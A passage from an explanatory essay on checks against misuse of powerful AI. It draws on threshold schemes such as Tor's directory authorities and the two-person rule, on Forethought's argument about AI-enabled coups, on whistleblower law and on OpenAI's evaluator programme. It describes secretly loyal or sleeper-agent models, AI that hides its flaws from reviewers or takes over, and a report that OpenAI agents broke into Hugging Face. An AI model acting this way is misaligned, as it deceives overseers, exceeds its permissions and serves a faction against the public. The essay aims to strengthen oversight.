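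Kolkman explains that in an emergency, staff could drill open the deposit boxes and use the cards inside without any volunteer, so the volunteers can't physically stop a determined operator. Their other job is to inspect the safe and the sealed bags for signs of a break-in and report publicly on what they find. A panel of AI checkers might likewise be unable to prevent a launch but still make a secret one much harder.

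### Tor's directory authorities

The Tor network hides who is communicating with whom by passing traffic through volunteer-run relays. A user's software needs a trustworthy list of relays, because a list full of an attacker's relays would expose the user. Nine servers called directory authorities vote on the list every hour, and at least five have to sign it.

The Tor Project's *Directory authority expectations* calls for around ten authorities, enough to survive individual failures but few enough to coordinate. It states that one bad authority should do little harm but a few together could do a lot, so the operators should differ in location, legal jurisdiction and software, and only a small minority may work for Tor or sit on its board.

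In January 2010, intruders broke into two of Tor's seven authorities, but they needed four to forge a list. The Tor Project (2010) replaced the affected keys. This is one of the few real cases where a threshold rule held, although it helped that the intruders apparently didn't realise what they had broken into.

Luo, Bhat and colleagues later showed in *Attacking and Improving the Tor Directory Protocol* that one corrupt authority could sometimes defeat the majority rule, which would otherwise take five. Suppose the eight honest authorities are split four against four over whether to list a certain relay. The corrupt one tells each group that it agrees with them, so each group sees a 5 to 4 majority for its own view and signs its own version of the list. The corrupt authority signs both, so two contradictory lists now have five signatures each. It can publish one and secretly give the other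 to a victim.

The researchers told Tor about the flaw in April 2022, and Tor added a monitor to detect such attacks in August 2023. A commander could try a similar attack on a panel of checkers by showing its members different versions of a design. The checkers can prevent this by all signing the same fingerprint of the model and comparing what they were shown before they vote.

Tor also illustrates common-cause failure. Luo and colleagues report that in January 2021 a flood of traffic aimed at the authorities stopped them from agreeing on a list and left Tor unavailable for several hours, without anyone having to corrupt an authority.

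### The two-person rule

The American military does not let anyone be alone with a nuclear weapon. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

If two officers must both approve an action, and each independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, both will be corrupt 0.25% of the time. But either one can block the action, which happens about 10% of the time if corrupt officers always refuse. The military accepts this because it has many crews.

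The two-person rule for nuclear weapons covers the people who handle the weapons and carry out orders, but not the decision to use them, which the US president can make alone. An AI project could likewise apply the rule in its server rooms and still let one leader decide whom the AI serves.

### Ceremonies where one honest person is enough

Some cryptographic systems need a set of public numbers generated from a secret that nobody may ever know. Anyone who knew the secret for Zcash, a digital currency, could have created counterfeit money. To prevent this, each participant in a setup ceremony adds a random number and then destroys it. An attacker needs every participant's number to reconstruct the secret, so the result is safe if even one participant was honest.

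According to *How do trusted setups work?* (2022), the original Zcash ceremony in 2016 had only six participants because the procedure was complicated. If each had a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that all six were corrupt would be about 1 in 64 million. Later methods allowed far more people to take part. The Ethereum Foundation (2024) counted 141,416 contributions to the Ethereum network's 2023 ceremony, which was open for 208 days. Even if 99.9% of those had been dishonest, about 141 would have been honest.

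A flaw in the software could still have exposed everyone's number at once. *KZG Ceremony Special Contributions* (Beekhuizen and Van Epps, 2023) describes how the organisers set aside two weeks for unusual contributions. Some participants generated their numbers on computers with no network connection and physically destroyed the hardware afterwards. A few such contributions probably improved security more than the last hundred thousand ordinary ones.

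Open recruitment is harmless in such a ceremony because dishonest newcomers can't outvote anybody. But it would be a serious mistake for a panel that decides by majority, because a plotter could send in accomplices until they outnumbered the other members, without bribing anyone. *The Need for Human Friendliness* overlooks this when it suggests that readily accepting more volunteers would defeat bribery.

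### What carries over to judging an AI design

Thresholds work very well for keys, because a key can be split so that no single holder learns anything useful. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the usual method in 1979. If two holders are required, the secret is the number where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one point on the line. Two holders can combine their points to find the line and the secret, but one point alone is consistent with every possible secret. Requiring five holders takes a curve that only five points can fix.

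An AI project could split the key that decrypts its model weights in this way. It could also build servers that will not load a model unless five of seven outsiders have signed its fingerprint. The holders would not need to understand the design. This would protect against the late edit that Elithrion feared, as long as the project kept no unencrypted copy of the weights and no servers that would load an unsigned model.

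A judgment can't be split among people the way a secret key can. Someone with four of the seven backup shares for the internet's root key learns nothing about the key, but one checker who understands an AI design can leak all of it. Each added checker therefore makes the design easier to steal, unlike the Ethereum ceremony, which became safer with each added participant. Dividing the design among specialists would limit what each could leak, but someone who had rigged one part would then need to bribe only the specialists checking that part.

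Key holders also have a much easier task than checkers. They follow a script, and anyone can later test whether a signature is valid, but there is no such test for a checker's approval.

A panel can gain some of the strength of a setup ceremony if its rules oblige it to rerun any demonstration of a flaw and forbid approval until the project has explained the result. A checker who finds a flaw can often demonstrate it, for example by giving the others an input that makes the model misbehave. Under this rule, a briber has to silence everyone who might find the flaw instead of merely winning a majority. Unlike a veto, the rule doesn't let a member block a sound design without producing something the others can see for themselves. It doesn't help with a flaw that nobody finds, or a worry that a checker can't turn into a demonstration.

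## When a small secret circle is itself the danger

A voting rule can't protect outsiders if the people in charge never convene a panel to vote. In a small secret project, the only people who can stop a bad decision may be a few close colleagues of whoever is making it.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions. He was responding to the Singularity Institute, which had opposed regulation partly because it expected the most advanced projects to attract the brightest researchers, who it thought were the most likely to make AI friendly. Hibbard expected rich and powerful people to try to use superintelligent AI for their own benefit, and thought that only broad political movements and elected governments could stop them.

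A commenter on LessWrong asked whether five friends are safer than a hundred strangers. Five friends are safer for keeping a project's secrets, because fewer people could leak them, but a plot among the five is also less likely to be exposed. Suppose each friend who learns of a plot has a 2% chance of exposing it, and each stranger 5%. The plot would stay secret about 90% of the time among five friends and less than 1% of the time among a hundred strangers. But the strangers protect the public only if the plotters can't carry out the plot without telling them.

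Large staffs do sometimes object to what their employers are doing. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). At OpenAI, 394 people signed. In September the company paused training of its most capable models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), though by then the head of Anthropic had also called for a slowdown. But staff pressure doesn't always favour oversight. In 2023 OpenAI's employees used it to bring back the chief executive the board had dismissed.

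### Too few people to notice a mistake

A small circle can also do great harm without meaning to. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects companies to keep their first AGI secret for months. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025) guessed that the public was already hearing about new abilities three to nine months after they first appeared. He expected this delay to grow because leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and attempts to shut them down.

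During those months, a few dozen people would have to find out whether the AI was aligned. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks hurried, largely automated development would produce at least a few failures in which the AI tries to stop people from noticing what is wrong. One such failure could be catastrophic. He concludes that the most likely result is a superhuman AI that is misaligned while the people in charge believe it is fine.

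A few dozen reviewers may be enough to find the flaws they are able to see, so Kokotajlo's argument is stronger as a point about the variety of reviewers than about their number. Secrecy keeps out people who use different methods and people who have nothing to lose if the review turns up bad news, and they are the most likely to find what the insiders can't.

He also explains why a company's leaders might tell the US president about the project, even if they were planning to take power. If the president didn't know, a whistleblower could get the project shut down. If the president already knew and had agreed to help protect it, the president's first thought about the whistleblower would be "Traitor!" On his account, telling one more person can make the secret safer for the plotters. This prediction could fail if the president distrusted the company.

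### How AI could replace a plotter's accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the fullest argument about deliberate plots in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It has five steps:

1. Taking power and keeping it requires many people. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to carry out orders, and workers have to keep the economy running, even under a dictator.
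2. Any of these people can refuse, and a leader who loses enough of them falls.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their jobs, including physical ones.
4. A leader has to earn people's loyalty and keep earning it, but the makers of an AI can train loyalty into it.
5. Whoever decides where that loyalty lies could therefore seize power with very few human helpers, and later discard those too.

A calculation shows why the number of helpers matters. Suppose each person who has to know about a plot independently has a 5% chance of exposing it.

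| People who have to know | Chance that somebody exposes the plot |
|---|---|
| 200 | Over 99.99% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 3 | 14% |

A plot that needs 200 people has almost no chance of staying secret, but if AI replaces 190 of them, the plot is more likely than not to stay secret. Copies of one AI model would tend to make the same choice, so the plotter loses the whole AI workforce if the model refuses to take part, but there may be nobody left to object if it agrees.

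Forethought describes three ways AI could reduce the number of people a plotter needs. One is an AI workforce openly loyal to an institution's leaders. In one scenario, a company trains a system to replace senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers persuade the company that these would hurt productivity. The system later carries out unethical but legal instructions, such as giving the next model a hidden loyalty. Nobody has to be planning a coup when the company makes its decision. In a military version, the army trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never specifies which comes first if the two conflict.

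A chief executive with an obedient AI workforce could also order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive, and those models would do the same to their successors. Eventually a government might buy one of them to run weapons. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they get a chance to act on it. Most of the teams in Anthropic's experiment found a planted objective, but they knew there was something to find. Forethought expects detection to be much harder when the company's technology is far ahead of its overseers'.

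The third way is for executives or officials to keep the most capable models for themselves, citing security. This doesn't require a disloyal AI. Forethought calculates that by 2030 a company could probably run millions or billions of copies of an AI that thinks as efficiently as a human brain. A small group with sole use of them could design weapons without employing anyone who might report it, or hack into military robots that others had already deployed. The group might not need to control a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

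*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (AI Futures Project, 2025) tells a story of this type, in which the head of a leading company takes power using secretly loyal AI. Group members' estimates of the chance that a chief executive will use AI to become a dictator range from 2% to 20%, provided that AI itself doesn't take over first. A tenfold range among colleagues suggests that nobody should rely on a particular number.

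### What the argument assumes, and where it is weak

All three routes require AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, when Forethought published its analysis. The first two also require governments and armies to put such systems in important positions. The argument does not depend on a single dominant company, a particular political system, or even anyone having solved alignment. A plotter could stage a coup with AI that only appeared loyal, and the coup might succeed for a while before the AI took over.

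AI could be a better safeguard than people, but only while nobody can retrain it in secret. A model that sincerely follows the law has no family to threaten and no salary to lose, and every copy of it would refuse an illegal order. Forethought accepts that there will be pressure to build AI this way, and recommends training AI research systems to refuse to insert secret loyalties. The public's protection would then depend most on the few dozen people who can change the model's training, and automation is reducing the need for them too.

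While automation is only partial, plotters would also still need engineers, data-centre staff, suppliers and friendly officials, any of whom might reveal the plot. Rival companies with similar models could help a government resist. Forethought agrees that the danger is significantly greater if one project is far ahead.

Another objection is that a leader determined to seize power would remove the safeguards first. Forethought concedes that a leader could remove many of them, but replies that one person can't remove government oversight or limits enforced by technical means, and that some leaders will be tempted only if they see an easy opportunity.

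The forecast is speculative, but the direction of the effect is clear, because each job that AI takes over in a company or an army removes a person who could have refused to do it. How much protection is lost depends on whether the AI would also refuse.

### The case for keeping quiet

Openness also puts the public at risk. Yudkowsky argued for a closed project on the grounds that leaked ideas would let somebody careless build an unsafe AI with much less work. Once a method is published, it can't be withdrawn from a terrorist group or a reckless company.

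The LessWrong post *Snowdenizing UFAI* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") contrasts this view with that of Ben Goertzel, who founded the open-source AI project OpenCog. Goertzel favoured complete openness because it would speed up everyone willing to expose their work to criticism, even if secretive and less careful groups borrowed from it. Who is right depends partly on who gains more from the shared ideas. If a careful project spends half its time on safety and shares all its work, a careless one gets everything it needs to catch up.

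Publicity can also intensify a race. A commenter on the post predicted that if someone leaked news of a superpower's unsafe AI, its backers would speed up and hide the work better. Another said the Manhattan Project's hiring had greatly helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb, and thought the United States should have chosen its staff more carefully even if that had delayed the American bomb by years. Someone replied that the Soviets could have managed without spies, because the bombing of Hiroshima had revealed the bomb's main secret.

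A leak about safety can also backfire. On 1 September 2026, *The Information* published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that could make the model harder to monitor. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such techniques. They had worked on such an agreement at OpenAI before the company dismissed them, and they deny being the source of the leak.

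Kokotajlo used to believe that openness would cause a race that somebody reckless might win. He now thinks the race is happening anyway, and that China's government will learn what American companies are doing whether or not the American public does. He cites the Manhattan Project, which Stalin knew about even though it was kept secret from Congress.

That reply is good when the rival has an excellent spy service. It is weaker when the danger comes from people without one, and even in wartime the project hid its work from Germany and Japan. The reply also works better for some kinds of information than others. A foreign government may learn little from news that a model can design a weapon, but it could learn a great deal from instructions for building the model.

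A commenter on Kokotajlo's post doubted that openness would spread power. The commenter argued that somebody has to decide what goals a superintelligence gets, and that if its developers went public to let everyone decide, the government might take control and pretend to run a fair process. The commenter also thought that nobody has a reliable way to combine the wishes of all humanity. These are serious problems for anyone who hopes publicity will lead to democratic control, but publicity could still prevent something worse by giving people time to object before anyone's control becomes permanent.

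### A pledge to leak

Whistleblowing can let particular warnings out while a project stays secret in general. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, *Snowdenizing UFAI* proposed making whistleblowing a norm among AI researchers. Researchers would sign a pledge to fight unsafe AGI by using internal channels, working with outside allies or revealing the risks to the public.

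In the post, the pledge was meant mainly to slow secret projects before anyone leaked. Managers who suspected their best researchers of sympathising with it would add checks, such as letting people open sensitive files only in pairs, and would turn away some good candidates. This would take time, and a project that couldn't trust its staff might never start.

Several commenters thought the pledge would backfire because employers could read the list of signers and hire other people. Suppose 20 out of 100 qualified researchers care strongly about safety and 10 of them sign. If the employer rejects those 10, the share of concerned people among the remaining candidates falls from 20% to 11%. The pledge would then have helped an unsafe project screen out its critics. The pledge could work if nearly everyone with the necessary talent signed, but no commenter described how to achieve that.

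Other doubts were about the signers themselves. One commenter compared the pledge to a promise of sexual abstinence, since people who sign don't know what they will want later. Another pointed out that about five million Americans held high security clearances, yet there had been perhaps ten or twenty leaks on ethical grounds in two decades. That is roughly one leak for every five to ten million person-years of holding a clearance, lower than any leak rate estimated earlier. But most clearance holders never see anything they think the public must know, so the figure doesn't show how the few who do will behave.

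Fear of leaks would also slow some countries more than others, and those slowed most might be the less dangerous ones. Leakers can harm careful projects too, because an employee who wrongly believes that such a project is reckless can do as much damage as a spy.

One commenter suggested a different pledge, in which people without the skills to build an AGI would promise money to anyone who suffered a great personal loss by exposing its risks. An employer can't screen out donors who never apply for a job, and the money would help make up for losses that would deter many insiders. Kokotajlo himself risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The bonds and deferred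 shares that discourage employees from selling secrets can also keep them from warning the public.

### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. The final text covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer on another team, who came across a hidden loyalty would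 not qualify.

The act also covers inside plots poorly. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes AI that helps make weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight or escapes its developer's control. An AI that secretly obeys the company's head hasn't escaped the developer's control. An employee who found one might have to rely on ordinary labour law, which protects people who report lawbreaking.

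American federal law has the same gap. In a 2024 open letter, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower protection did not help them, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Specific protection for AI employees was still only a proposal in August 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The next month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, Lau and colleagues report.

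The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects more people, including contractors, former staff and volunteers. They can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act. The protection for volunteers would help an unpaid panel of checkers. But the directive is of limited use to someone employed in San Francisco, and it too applies only to breaches of the law.

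Even with a good law, employees may struggle to prove why they lost their jobs. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. A former xAI engineer has sued in California, saying the company fired him after he repeatedly warned of risks from its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

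### Three departures from OpenAI

The clearest recent dispute over the line between assurance and leaking became public on 1 October 2026. OpenAI had dismissed two safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and a programme manager, Jasmine Wang. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*, relays a Bloomberg source's allegation that they gave company details, including some about how OpenAI builds its systems, to an outside group that tests AI models. OpenAI announced only that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures.

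A week later the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate how its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. He says OpenAI told him, without details and never in writing, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

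Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep their models easy to monitor. He says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. Korbak and colleagues say he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed.

In Wang's case, she says, OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The executive had given her access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but they hadn't. According to the letter, when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

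OpenAI disputes this account, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that all three had broken its rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also released an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and denied that OpenAI fires people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

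Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter, but their accounts could both be true. The letter acknowledges that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. The three employees could have followed what they understood to be normal practice and still told outsiders more than the company allowed. In that case, a clear written list of what staff may share with an evaluator would have protected both them and the project's secrets.

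Whatever the real reason, the dismissals may make OpenAI's remaining staff less willing to talk to outside checkers. That would be a loss even if the company was right to dismiss people, because staff can tell outsiders with limited time where to look.

### Sharing access without giving away the weights

Most proposals for serving both aims start by separating what the public needs to know from what a thief would want. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their models' internal test scores once these pass a set level, together with a safety case, which explains why the company thinks it is not endangering anyone. The public could comment on the safety case, and employees could do so without having their posts vetted first. At least ten thousand outside researchers, heavily monitored, could question every model in internal use, while the company kept the weights.

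Kokotajlo expects this to put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into examining the safety case. The researchers would be poor at keeping the model's abilities secret, but the plan would make those public anyway. Misuse is a bigger worry. If one researcher in a thousand had bad intentions, ten people with bad intentions would have access to a model that might lack the safeguards of a public release. Questioning a model from outside also may not reveal a hidden loyalty. In Anthropic's experiment, the one team limited to that method failed.

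The plan would give outsiders a chance to learn of a bad decision while there was still time to fight it, but, as Kokotajlo admits, it would not stop a small group from making the decisions.

Forethought proposes stronger limits on concentrated power. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power and what rules their models follow, and would protect their systems against their own senior executives as well as outsiders. Several independent institutions would have access to the most capable models, so that no small group had sole use of them. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no single person would control enough of it to stage a coup.

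Security depends heavily on how the institutions get access. If three of them each held a copy of the weights, and each copy had a 5% chance of being stolen within five years, the chance of at least one theft would be about 14%. Letting all three use a model on one well-guarded set of servers would avoid most of this extra risk, but whoever ran the servers could cut them off. A contract or law could require continued access, and a threshold rule could prevent one executive from ending it.

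OpenAI has begun a limited trial of shared access. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company said that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would place people inside it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of Apollo's and METR's assessments of OpenAI. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The assessors can see some unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. OpenAI can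 ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agree. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to its employees. Korbak accuses OpenAI of quietly abandoning the September pledge. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

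The rules on conversations are the most restrictive part for anyone worried about an inside plot. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the two sides can't discuss anything of substance until OpenAI is involved. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These rules make it harder for an employee to give away a training method by accident. They also mean that an employee who suspected the company's leaders would have to let the company know before telling an assessor why.
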